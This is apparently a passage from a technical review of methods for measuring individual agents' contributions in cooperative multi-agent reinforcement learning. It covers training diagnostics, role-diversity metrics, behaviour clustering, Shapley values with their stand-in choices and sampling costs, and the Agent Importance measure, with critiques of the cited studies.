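$$B=\frac{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log N}$$

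B is 1 if all agents took part equally often and 0 if one agent did everything. With two agents, a 9–1 split gives 0.47. If one of three agents never takes part, B can't exceed log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The three-agent MAPPO teams with full vision averaged 0.93, so permanently idle agents can't have been common among them. With limited vision, MAPPO averaged 0.85 and IPPO 0.78.

The spread of deliveries is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the robots' delivery counts divided by their mean. Lower values mean a more even split, except when no robot delivers anything, in which case the software again records zero.

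Neither number shows which agent was idle, since 9–1 and 1–9 splits give the same result. Deciding about one robot requires the individual counts, which the warehouse software stores. An evaluator could also split forced idling by agent, because the choices and positions in a STAT log show which agent lost each task.

### How policies change during training

Abdallah's finding that agents can keep changing behind a flat performance curve led to a small set of tools for cooperative MARL. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, track three quantities for each agent. The first is policy entropy, which Abdallah also used:

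$$H(\pi_i)=-\sum_{a}\pi_i(a\mid o_i)\log\pi_i(a\mid o_i)$$

Foraging has six actions, so the entropy is log 6, about 1.79, if all are equally likely, and 0 if the agent is certain what to do. Agent update divergence compares the current policy πᵢ with the old policy πᵢ′:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_i')=\sum_{a}\pi_i(a\mid o_i)\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid o_i)}{\pi_i'(a\mid o_i)}$$

It is near zero when training has stopped changing the agent. Both of these require the policy's probabilities, which a log of actions alone does not contain. Task switching uses only recorded actions:

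$$\mathcal{T}_i=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{t}\mathbf{a}_i^t\Big)$$

The vector **a**ᵢᵗ has a 1 for the action the agent chose at step t and a 0 for every other action, so the sum counts how often it chose each one. The name is misleading because the order of the actions makes no difference. An agent that alternates between two actions gets the same result as one that switches once, halfway through.

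The softmax function also exaggerates differences between action counts. It raises e to the power of each count and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an agent uses one action 50 times and another 45 times, the formula gives 99.3% and 0.7%. Simple proportions would be easier to interpret.

Khlifi and colleagues trained five algorithms with shared parameters on seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks, with ten runs each. MAA2C almost certainly outperformed MAPPO in foraging, and Khlifi and colleagues used the three measures to look for the reason. The MAA2C agents learned slowly at first, then changed a great deal and became more certain of their actions. The MAPPO agents seemed stuck with a poor policy for over a million steps and came to favour one movement action. The researchers suspect that MAPPO's limit on the size of each update was the cause.

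This is a reasonable guess, but they did not vary the limit to test it. The plots behind it show one run of one foraging task, so the ten-run comparison supports the finding that MAA2C did better but not the explanation. Even three runs can be too few. In *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, Hong (2026) found in three runs that one type of unit in a StarCraft team gave most weight to the frontline units when choosing its actions. With five runs, it gave most weight to the support units in four of them.

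Khlifi and colleagues also noticed that successful MAPPO and MAA2C teams in the warehouse often used the no-op, while the unsuccessful IQL team did not. They suggest that algorithms based on Q-values may fail there partly because they do not learn when to do nothing, as well as because rewards are rare. This is less convincing given that the best four-robot warehouse team in Cardei and colleagues' study, trained with IPPO, made 18.5 deliveries per episode and practically never used the no-op. That result shows that a team can do well without the action, although it does not directly refute the suggestion because the two studies trained their teams differently. A better test would be to block the no-op in a successful team and see whether deliveries fall.

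The agents within each team had similar curves, which Khlifi and colleagues attributed to parameter sharing. Agents with similar curves may still contribute unequally. For example, two robots with the same policy may do very different amounts of work because one starts next to the requested shelves.

### Measuring how much agents differ

Earlier work compared agents with each other. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, defined three distances between two agents and averaged each over all pairs in the team.

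The action-based distance starts from each agent's average policy over a window of 2n + 1 steps around step T, and adds the KL divergences in both directions:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{2n+1}\sum_{t=T-n}^{T+n}\pi_i^t, \qquad d_{act}(i,j)=D_{KL}(r_i\|r_j)+D_{KL}(r_j\|r_i)$$

Hu and colleagues average over time because two footballers passing a ball back and forth do different things at any one moment but have the same role. The trajectory-based distance depends on how much two agents' fields of view overlap, and less overlap means more diversity. The contribution-based distance is the difference between the agents' value estimates, scaled between 0 and 1.

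The last of these does not measure contribution, because Hu and colleagues took their values from VDN. Training determines only the sum of VDN's per-agent estimates, not the differences between them.

They used role diversity mainly to choose training methods, recommending separate networks when action-based diversity is high and advising against communication when the agents' views overlap by less than about 30%. Results from two SMAC battles give the advice on communication some support. Tripling the agents' sight range lowered the final reward from 17.5 to 12.1 in a battle with 21% overlap, but raised it from 10.4 to 11.1 in one with 47% overlap.

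The evidence for the first rule is mixed. Two particle tasks had nearly the same action-based diversity, 17.6 and 17.8, but a threshold on diversity could not have predicted both results. In the first task, separate networks gained 53.2 points over a common starting level, while a shared network gained only 15.9. In the second, the shared network did slightly better, gaining 59.2 points to the separate networks' 57.3.

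Another difficulty is that action-based distance compares agents in different situations. Two defenders with the same policy will act differently if only one of them is near the ball. *System Neural Diversity*, or SND, avoids this by giving both policies the same observations. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) defines it for n agents and a set O of observations as

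$$SND=\frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\sum_{o\in O}W_2(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o))$$

W₂, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one probability distribution would have to shift to match the other. The calculation requires the policies themselves. *Graph-SND* (2026) adds that the agents must share observation and action spaces, so comparing a camera drone with a forklift would take extra work.

*System Neural Diversity* (2023), which introduced the measure, acknowledges that reducing behaviour to one number loses much information. The table of distances between pairs of agents is more useful than their average for studying one agent, because it shows whether that agent differs from all its teammates. But an agent may differ because it is idle or a specialist.

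### Finding patterns without choosing them first

All the measures so far require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, wanted to find patterns of behaviour without specifying them. Their method, MOHBA, uses only recorded states and actions. It works as follows:

1. One neural network summarises each recorded episode as a short list of numbers, the joint code, and another produces a similar code for each agent.
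2. A third network tries to predict each agent's actions from the state and that agent's code, so the codes have to capture how the agents behave.
3. Training also keeps each agent's code predictable from the joint code, which links individual behaviour to team behaviour.
4. Episodes with similar codes form clusters, which a person can inspect.

In one test, three agents earned reward by climbing any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar returns, but the codes showed that agents 0 and 2 had chosen different hills in the two runs, while agent 1 had behaved the same way in both. In another test, two agents had to coordinate on where to go, and in one training run the team kept switching between two patterns. The individual codes showed that the switching came from agent 1, which kept changing its preference while agent 0 kept the same one. A curve of the team's return could not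 have shown which agent was causing the switching.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also clustered a mix of 400 episodes from four stages of OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which two hiders and two seekers use boxes and ramps. The clusters matched the labels that people had given the four stages, such as "fort building", although the method had no access to them. This is encouraging, but the policies came from distinct stages of training and may have been easy to tell apart.

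A person still has to interpret the clusters. For example, if a cluster contains episodes in which an agent stands in a corner, they have to work out whether it is waiting, guarding something or doing nothing useful. The method also needs a large collection of episodes, so it is better suited to studying many training runs than to quickly checking one team.

### Where recorded episodes fall short

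Logs record who did what, how often, and what happened next, but not what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. This makes it hard to tell whether agents respond to each other at all. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, faced this problem with three predators chasing a faster prey. They compared predators trained with MADDPG to two types that followed fixed rules. "Chasers" headed straight for the prey and ignored each other, while "spring" predators moved as if connected by springs.

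Barton and colleagues measured influence with convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology. If predator A influences predator B, B's movements contain information about A's, so an analyst can partly reconstruct A's path from B's. The reconstruction should improve as the analyst uses more of the recording. But all three predators also react to the prey, so their paths may be related even if they ignore each other.

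Barton and colleagues therefore could not rely on ordinary recordings. During testing, they made one predator move like a double pendulum, regardless of the prey, and checked whether the other predators reacted to it.

| Predators | Average reward | Influence of the altered predator |
|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | None detectable |
| Spring | 4.29 | Strong |
| MADDPG | 13.70 | Very weak |

The MADDPG predators earned by far the most reward but hardly reacted to their altered teammate. Barton and colleagues conclude that high performance doesn't establish coordination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the MADDPG predators never coordinated, because they may have learned to respond to a teammate that hunts and ignore one that moves aimlessly. To find out what an agent's presence or actions change, an evaluator has to intervene, as Barton and colleagues did,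 or calculate the result of an intervention, as Agent Importance does by replacing one agent's action with a no-op.

Even where counts are enough, an evaluator has to choose which events to count, and Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that their four dimensions don't settle this for a new environment. That choice can determine which team looks well coordinated. In STAT, IQL had the highest conflict rate in seven of the nine configurations, while in two-agent foraging it had the lowest rate of failed loads. An evaluator who had studied only one of these environments might have called IQL the worst coordinator or the best. Even within STAT's 100-task configuration, IQL's agents clash six times as often as MAA2C's if we count contested tasks, and nine times as often if we count idle agents. It would be harder to pick the most flattering figure if evaluators chose their measures before seeing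 the results and published the counts for each agent.

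## Shapley values: removing agents in every combination

The most direct way to learn what an agent adds is to run the team without it. Suppose that in a team of three robots, only C can unlock a storeroom, and A and B can each carry parcels out of it. The team earns 10 points if C works with at least one of A and B, and nothing otherwise. Removing either A or B leaves the score at 10, because the other can still carry the parcels. Removing C reduces the score to 0. Measured by removing one robot at a time, A and B each contribute 0 points and C contributes 10.

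An engineer who took these figures as each robot's worth might sell both A and B, and the team would then earn nothing. Each carrier was removed while the other was still working, so the engineer also has to test smaller groups to find out that the team needs one of the two.

### Averaging over every order of joining

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. A coalition is any subset S of the team, and v(S) is the return it earns. If the agents join one at a time until the team is complete, an agent's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible joining orders.

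| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 5/3 | 5/3 | 20/3 |

For a team of n agents, let s be the number of agents in S, and let Δᵢ(S) be the change in v when agent i joins S. Then

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{S:\;i\notin S}s!\,(n-1-s)!\;\Delta_i(S)$$

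The n agents can join in n! orders. The agents in S can arrive before agent i in s! orders, and the rest can follow in (n − 1 − s)! orders, so each coalition's weight is the share of orders in which exactly its members come before agent i. Robot A adds value only when it joins the coalition containing just C. It adds 10 there, and that coalition has a weight of 1/6, so Robot A's Shapley value is 10/6, or 5/3.

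Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, known as axioms:

- Efficiency: the agents' values add up to what the full team earns, minus whatever it would earn with no agents.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two others, such as income from deliveries and savings on electricity, each agent's value is the sum of its values for the two.

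Contributions measured by single removals do not always satisfy efficiency. They happen to add up to 10 for A, B and C, but if the team needed all three robots to earn any reward, each removal would reduce the team's reward by 10 and the contributions would add up to 30.

### What the values tell an engineer about redundancy

Single removals predict the effect of one breakdown. Losing A or B alone doesn't lower the team's return, but losing C reduces it to zero, so the engineer should buy a spare for C. A's Shapley value of 5/3 shows that A is useful in at least some combination, but no breakdown lowers the return by that amount. Losing A alone lowers it by 0, and losing both carriers lowers it by 10.

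A team without redundancy can have the same Shapley values. Suppose A and B each earn 5/3 on their own, C earns 20/3, and none of them affects the others. Removing A then lowers the team's total by 5/3. The engineer can tell the two teams apart by comparing each agent's Shapley value with the drop when only that agent is removed, because the two match for every agent only in the team without redundancy.

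The Shapley interaction index measures such effects for each pair of agents. In the notation above, the definition in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) becomes

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)!}\sum_{S:\;i,j\notin S}s!\,(n-2-s)!\;\big[\Delta_i(S\cup\{j\})-\Delta_i(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is how much agent j's presence changes agent i's marginal contribution. A negative index means the agents are redundant, and a positive index means they complement each other. In the storeroom team, the index is −5 for A and B, and +5 for C with either carrier. In the team of independent robots, it is 0 for every pair. *Det-MASO* (2026) uses the index this way for a team of agents that generate factors for an investment portfolio, computing it exactly after training.

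*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) proposes a simpler score for pairs, also meant to be positive for complementary agents and negative for redundant ones. The score is the loss from removing both agents minus the losses from removing each alone. For the redundant pair A and B, this gives 10 − 0 − 0 = 10, so the published formula labels them as cooperative. Reversing the sign corrects this.

No method of scoring agents individually can avoid the problem entirely. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that fixed scores for individual agents can add up to the value of every coalition only if the agents never interact. For example, A and C together earn 10, but their Shapley values add up to 25/3. For a team of three, an evaluator can publish the results of all eight coalitions, which contain more information than any summary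 of them.

### Sampling coalitions instead of testing them all

Each agent is either in a coalition or out of it, so n agents form 2ⁿ coalitions. Chance also affects the returns, so each coalition has to play many episodes. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, therefore estimate the values from a random sample of coalitions, which is known as a Monte Carlo method:

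1. Choose an agent i and draw a random coalition that contains it.
2. Play an episode in which the coalition's members follow their trained policies and a stand-in, such as a no-op, replaces the actions of everyone else. Record the team's return.
3. Play another episode with the same coalition, but replace agent i's actions too.
4. Subtract the second return from the first.
5. Repeat this M times and average the differences, then do the same for every other agent.

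Each repetition takes two episodes, so the whole procedure takes 2Mn.

| Agents | Coalitions | Episodes for all coalitions, at 1,000 each | Episodes for sampling, with M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 64,000 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.05 billion | 40,000 |

Sampling saves little computation for a team of three but makes the calculation possible for a team of twenty. It is still slow, and with M = 1,000, the calculation took about ten hours for five agents in one simple game on a six-core desktop processor. Agent Importance reduces the computation further by removing only one agent, for one step at a time.

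Coalitions must also be drawn with the right probabilities, which Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2024) state in *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. These are equivalent to first drawing the number of teammates, with every number from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then choosing that many teammates at random. Heuillet and colleagues ask only for a random coalition, which a reader might draw by tossing a coin for each teammate. In the storeroom team, this would give A and B 2.5 each and C 7.5, which add up to 12.5 instead of 10.

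### Predators and apple pickers

Heuillet and colleagues first tested the method on three predators chasing a faster prey in the particle environment. They trained five models with the same settings, using MADDPG for the predators. For each model they estimated Shapley values with M = 1,000, using random actions for absent predators, and counted each predator's catches over 2,000 episodes.

All three predators had the same top speed, yet some caught the prey much more often than others. Their Shapley values ranked them in the same order as their number of catches. The sampled values differed by 5% on average from the exact ones, which were computed from all coalitions with 1,000 episodes each.

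In the second experiment, the three predators had top speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, and the prey had a top speed of 1.3. The faster a predator was, the more prey it caught and the higher its Shapley value. Sampling error averaged 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose Shapley value was so close to zero that even a small error was a large percentage of it.

The matching ranks are encouraging, but three predators can be ranked in only six ways, and any sensible measure should put a predator last if it moves at a tenth of another's speed. Catches are also an imperfect measure of contribution, because a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate helps the team without catching anything.

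The other game, Harvest, is a social dilemma. Six agents pick apples on a small map, and a tree stops producing if they strip it bare, so each agent's greed can hurt the group. Heuillet and colleagues trained one team and used its combined reward as the score. With no-ops for absent agents and M = 1,000, five agents had nearly equal Shapley values, and the sixth, Agent 5, had a value near zero. The researchers watched the game and saw Agent 5 wander without picking apples and sometimes bump into the edge of the map, which costs points.

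Heuillet and colleagues then took Agent 5 off the map. The team's reward stayed at about 450, and the other agents' Shapley values hardly changed. This is the most convincing result in the paper because it tests a prediction, although removing each agent once from the full team would probably have shown that Agent 5 was dispensable with much less computation. They also suggest that training five agents from the start might be enough, but they did not test this, and five agents trained together might learn different behavior.

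They repeated the estimates during training, with M = 500. They used the Shapley values to trace a drop in reward equality at one checkpoint to an agent that was contributing little. The average Shapley value also rose and fell with the team's reward, but this follows from efficiency if a motionless team earns nothing. The values did not show whether the agents harvested sustainably, because the total reward does not depend on when they pick the apples.

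### Choosing a stand-in for an absent agent

Heuillet and colleagues compared three stand-ins for a removed agent: doing nothing, acting at random, and taking the action of a randomly chosen teammate from the coalition. The agents compared with each other similarly under all three, but their values differed greatly. In Harvest, the average gap between doing nothing and taking a teammate's action was 73.1 points. The team earned about 450, so an equal share for each of the five active agents would be about 90. Changing the stand-in can therefore change an agent's value by most of what an active agent contributes.

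The values were lower with the two moving stand-ins than with the no-op. Heuillet and colleagues attribute this to the harm that random movement does, for example by stripping trees, and recommend the no-op as the most faithful choice. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with efficiency, the property that the values add up to the full team's return minus the return with every agent replaced. The full team contains no stand-ins, so if random actions lower the sum of the values, a team of random movers must earn more than a motionless one, possibly because it picks some apples by accident.

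Mahjoub and colleagues describe this result as showing that the no-op approximates the true Shapley value most accurately, but each stand-in produces its own v, with its own exact Shapley values, so there is no single true value to approximate. When Heuillet and colleagues compared sampled values with exact ones, they used the same stand-in for both.

The axioms apply to any v, so they don't determine how we should remove an agent. In the storeroom team, suppose we remove a carrier by switching it off and leaving it in the doorway, where it blocks the other one. Only the full team then earns anything, so all three robots have a Shapley value of 10/3. If we take the carrier away instead, A's value is 5/3, and both sets of values satisfy every axiom.

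Researchers who use Shapley values to explain single predictions face the same problem when they "remove" an input, such as a loan applicant's income. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the ways of doing this give such different results that Shapley's uniqueness theorem no longer means much. A review, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), adds that the criteria for choosing a value to replace the removed input can be unclear. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) still warns that the options are not interchangeable.

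Evaluators of agents have one advantage, which is that they can often choose the stand-in to match an event they care about.

| Stand-in | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | What if the agent stops where it is? | It may block others, and some tasks have no such action. |
| Random actions | What if the agent had learned nothing? | It may do damage, or useful work by accident. |
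| A teammate's action | What if the agent copied a teammate? | The action may make no sense from where the agent is. |
| An older version of the agent | What has training added since then? | The answer depends on which version we choose. |
| Taking the agent away | What if the team had one agent fewer? | The software has to run with a smaller team. |

Ruggeri and colleagues give a good example of a stand-in that matches a real event. In their simulated mobile network, three agents each adjust the tilt of an antenna. To remove an agent, they set its antenna's power to zero, so its users had to connect to the others. Keeping the same tilt, the obvious no-op, would have left the antenna serving phones. The resulting values describe the effect of losing an antenna, which a network operator might face.

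*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) also removes agents thoroughly, in a system where language models compete for tasks and help judge the competition. It takes a removed agent out of the pool of candidates, the jury and the shared memory. When the system ran without shared memory, the largest model had the highest Shapley value throughout, even where the system selected other models more often. Its Shapley value included its work on the jury, which a count of selections would have missed.

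Even a realistic stand-in can put teammates in situations they never met in training. A trained robot may act poorly when a partner freezes, so the team's return may fall for that reason rather than because the partner's work is lost. This problem is worse for Shapley values than for single removals because Shapley values weight all coalition sizes equally. In a team of ten, an agent joins 4.5 active teammates on average while the others are frozen, and only a tenth of the weight falls on the case in which all nine teammates are active.

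One reply is that an engineer wants to know how the team copes with a frozen robot. That is a good reason to remove one or two robots, but not to give the same weight to a coalition in which nine out of ten are frozen, if this will never happen in use. *Feature Importance* (2023) makes a similar objection about statistical models, where it is unclear why one variable's importance should depend on every possible smaller model. An evaluator could leave out unrealistic coalitions, although the result would no longer be a Shapley value and might not satisfy all the axioms. Training the team with randomly missing members would also make the test fairer, but it would change the team the evaluator set out to study.

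Ben-Gal and Tong describe another option, which they call retention. We average over the actions an agent might have taken under its current policy instead of deleting the agent, so its teammates see only behaviour that is normal for it. But this changes the question to whether the agent did better than usual. If C always unlocks the storeroom in the same way, its contribution under retention is zero, however much the team depends on it. Ben-Gal and Tong treat the choice between removal and retention as a modelling decision, which seems right.

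### Values for a single situation

Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that their values can't explain a single episode or action. The two episodes in each pair also start differently and are affected by chance, so part of the difference between them is unrelated to the agent.

Ruggeri and colleagues addressed both problems by starting every episode from the same state and giving both episodes in a pair the same random seed, which fixes the chance events. The resulting "local" Shapley value measures what an agent adds from that state onwards. Averaging the local values over many states gives a global value like the earlier method's.

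In one chase with three predators, one predator's local value was close to zero from step 5, which suggests that it could have stopped without affecting the outcome. Just before the catch, at step 14, the values of the other two dropped sharply because either could now make the catch alone. A low local value can therefore mean that an agent is useless, or that it has a good substitute at that moment.

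To test accuracy, Ruggeri and colleagues made the chase fully predictable, so one episode per coalition was enough to calculate exact local values. Their sampled estimates were much closer to the exact values than were those the agents had learned in training with SQDDPG, an algorithm that uses Shapley values to assign credit. The learned values were only slightly better than random numbers. This is a useful warning about learned credit but a weak test of the sampling, because with three agents, even two samples per agent take 12 episodes, while the exact calculation takes eight.

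The global values resembled each predator's share of catches, with a cosine similarity of more than 0.997 (1 means identical proportions). However, cosine similarity can be high even when proportions differ noticeably. For example, shares of 30%, 40% and 30% have a similarity of 0.99 with an even split.

Local values still compare the agent's policy with inaction for the rest of the episode, so they can't isolate one bad move. Dividing blame for a particular failure also takes further steps. Local values require a simulator that can return to any chosen state. For a physical warehouse, someone would first have to build a simulator that accurately reproduces the robots' behaviour.

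*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a second set of agents instead of sampling coalitions. At each step, these "masking agents" decide which members of the finished team can act at random without changing its expected reward. The members they don't randomise count as important. On seven tasks, the resulting explanations were 11% to 118% more faithful than those of rival methods, by the researchers' own measure. But the training also favours randomising as many members as possible, and its objective doesn't require identical members to be treated alike. In the storeroom team, it could randomise A but not B, or the reverse, even if the two carriers were identical.

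To make the calculation faster, Beechey and Simsek (2025) introduce FastSVERL in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. It is a scalable approximation that can adapt as agents' behaviour changes. This would help with large teams, but evaluators would still have to choose a stand-in for each removed agent. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead applies the Shapley idea to teammates' policies and value estimates, producing scores called Intended Cooperation Values.

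### Shapley values as a training signal

Many papers on Shapley values in MARL use them to train a team rather than to evaluate it. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) trains a central critic to estimate the team's return from all agents' observations and actions. The algorithm then replaces the actions of different groups of agents with a default action and records how the critic's estimate changes. It uses a sample of these changes to approximate each agent's Shapley value at each step, and updates the agent's policy with that value.

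In training, v is the critic's estimate, and both the critic and the agents keep changing. An evaluator instead keeps the policies fixed and measures returns in episodes that the team actually plays. Li and colleagues report that their algorithm outperforms earlier ones on SMAC, especially in the harder battles. This supports using their credits to train agents, but it doesn't show that the credits measure contribution accurately. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the valid contribution signals they study have the same expected effect on training as the shared reward, and can help only by reducing noise.

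Some training methods are also further from Shapley values than their names suggest. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts from the Shapley formula, but to save time it compares each recorded run with a version in which one agent is missing. This single removal would give no credit to either carrier in the storeroom team. Methods that learn a value for many coalitions tend to be unstable in training, according to *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

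The theory behind such methods may not cover redundant teams either. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) relies on a theorem that Shapley values are "stable" in convex games, meaning that no coalition receives less than it could earn alone. In a convex game, an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one within it. The storeroom game isn't convex, because robot A adds 10 to C but nothing to B and C together. Its Shapley values aren't stable, since A and C receive 25/3 between them but could earn 10 without B.

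## Agent Importance: removing one agent for one step

Even with sampling, Shapley values take thousands of extra episodes. Comparing the full team only with the team minus one agent, and only for one step at a time, takes far less computation. This comparison was first used to train agents, under the name "difference reward".

### The difference reward

In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied large groups of learning agents. If every agent learns from the team's reward G, an agent in a group of hundreds can hardly tell what its own move did, because everyone else's moves change G too. They proposed to reward agent i with a difference instead:

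$$D_i = G(\mathbf{a}) - G(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here **a**₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' moves and cᵢ is a fixed move that replaces agent i's own. The second term doesn't depend on agent i's move, so any change of move that raises the agent's difference reward Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. When cᵢ is equivalent to removing the agent, Dᵢ is the team's reward minus what it would have been without the agent. Wolpert and Tumer named their version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film.

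They tested difference rewards on a problem in which each player picks a night of the week to go to a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·exp(−x/c), so empty and crowded nights are both worth little. With c = 6, a night with ten visitors is worth 1.89 and would be worth 2.01 with nine, so each of the ten has a difference reward of −0.12. On a night with three visitors, each has a difference reward of 0.39, so players learn to move to the quieter night.

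Players who learned from the difference did much better than players who learned from G, and the gap grew with the number of players. The best replacement was an "average" move, a seventh of a visit to every night, which removed the most noise from the learning signal even though no player could actually make it. An evaluator usually wants to know what happens without the agent, so absence or inaction is a more natural replacement.

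### From a reward to a measurement

Mahjoub and colleagues use the same difference to evaluate agents. If rₜ is the team's reward at step t, and rₜ⁻ⁱ is the reward at that step when agent i performs a no-op, the Agent Importance of agent i over T evaluation steps is

$$I_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t-r_t^{-i}\right)$$

Both rewards must come from exactly the same state, and most simulators can't undo a step. The procedure therefore works with copies:

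1. Before each step, copy the simulator in its current state, once for every agent.
2. Carry out the team's chosen actions in the original and record the reward.
3. In agent i's copy, carry out the same actions, except that agent i does nothing. Record that reward too.
4. Subtract the second reward from the first and add the result to agent i's total.
5. Continue the episode from the original. The copies play no further part.

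A team of n agents needs n + 1 simulator steps for every step of evaluation, while an exact Shapley value needs one for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. Mahjoub and colleagues timed both on foraging tasks, averaging three runs:

| Agents | Ordinary step (seconds) | With Agent Importance | With exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| 4 | 0.0023 | 0.0118 | 0.0313 |
| 10 | 0.0038 | 0.0392 | 3.54 |
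| 20 | 0.0088 | 0.170 | 8,065 |
| 50 | 0.0401 | 1.69 | Too slow to run |

With 20 agents, the exact calculation took over two hours for a single step. Nobody would test every coalition for a team that large, so this comparison overstates the practical advantage of Agent Importance. A comparison with sampled coalitions would have been more useful.

The number of simulator steps grows linearly with the number of agents, but the running time grew about 43-fold between 10 and 50 agents because each step also takes longer in a larger simulation. Memory can be a bigger obstacle, and Mahjoub and colleagues gave some timing runs 200 GB to hold all the copies of the simulator. The method also needs a simulator that software can copy. They could not easily copy the StarCraft II engine behind SMAC, so they used SMAClite.

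### How well it agrees with other measures

Agent Importance considers only the full team and the teams with one agent missing, so it handles redundant agents poorly, as any single removal does. In foraging, suppose agents with levels 1 and 2 together load a food item of level 3. The load fails if either is missing, so each gets credit for the whole item. If an agent with level 3 joins them, the load still succeeds when any one of the three is removed, so all three get zero credit.

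Despite this, the scores were close to Shapley values. The correlation, averaged over runs, algorithms, tasks and agents, was 0.97 for teams of two and 0.96 for teams of three and four. In a SMAClite battle with three identical marines, the two measures ranked the agents the same way nearly every time. In a battle with two types of unit, agreement fell to 90% for two agents of the same type. Mahjoub and colleagues suggest that leaving out the smaller coalitions may cause errors when agents are closely related.

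The foraging and warehouse environments also record individual rewards, which the agents never received in training. Agent Importance correlated strongly with these as well, though Shapley values ranked the agents a little more consistently. The warehouse evidence is weaker than it looks because rankings matched best for IQL, QMIX and VDN, which earned almost no reward there. Measures agree easily when all agents score zero, so the successful teams are a better test. Agreement dropped for both measures when teams made deliveries. For MAPPO and MAA2C, Shapley values sometimes matched the individual rewards less than 90% of the time, which Mahjoub and colleagues attribute to the many steps without any reward.

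In another test, three foraging agents had fixed levels of 1, 2 and 3 instead of random ones. Agents with higher levels can load more of the food, so they should contribute more. Agent Importance ranked them in the expected order for all five algorithms, with and without parameter sharing, when results were combined over ten runs. This is good evidence that the measure can recover large differences in ability from a shared reward, at least when agents earn that reward through actions that take effect immediately.

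### What it found in trained teams

Mahjoub and colleagues then used the measure to try to explain earlier results. MAA2C had beaten MAPPO in foraging, which was surprising because the single-agent version of MAPPO usually beats that of MAA2C. Over seven tasks and ten runs, MAA2C's normalised return was 0.97 and MAPPO's was 0.85 (interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results). On a task with three agents and five food items, the MAA2C agents ended training with more equal importance than the MAPPO agents.

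Equal importance is reasonable to look for in this environment because levels change at random with every episode, so no agent has a lasting advantage. Any lasting gap between agents must come from what they learned. Mahjoub and colleagues conclude that the MAA2C agents adapted better to changing levels. But the importance scores come from one training run, and nobody tested whether making the MAPPO agents more equal would raise their return. Khlifi and colleagues attributed the same result to the MAPPO agents getting stuck with a poor policy. Both explanations could be right, or the poor policy could have caused the inequality.

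MAA2C's advantage disappeared in foraging when each agent had its own network instead of sharing parameters. MAPPO then led with 0.93, and MAA2C had 0.42. An explanation for MAA2C's advantage has to account for this change.

The second use of the measure was to study parameter sharing. On a task with three agents and three food items, IQL, VDN and QMIX agents had fairly equal importance when they shared a network. With separate networks, a few agents dominated, especially under IQL and VDN. This finding also comes from one run. Mahjoub and colleagues connect the inequality to lower returns. Without sharing, IQL's score over all seven tasks did drop from 0.71 to 0.34, but QMIX's rose from 0.58 to 0.77. These comparisons assume that both sets of scores use the same scale.

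They showed single runs because agent 0 might become the main collector in one run and a helper in the next, so an average for "agent 0" over ten runs would mean little. But the spread of importance within a team doesn't depend on how the agents are numbered. Reporting that spread for all ten runs would have made both findings more convincing.

The third case was MMM2, a StarCraft battle with several types of unit. The agents settled into groups that differed in importance, and units of the same type could end up in different groups. The main comparison uses a single run, as is the paper's usual practice, but a follow-up on parameter sharing uses five. In this battle, MAA2C performed worse with shared parameters, and its groups became more distinct with separate networks. MAPPO performed about equally well with shared or separate networks.

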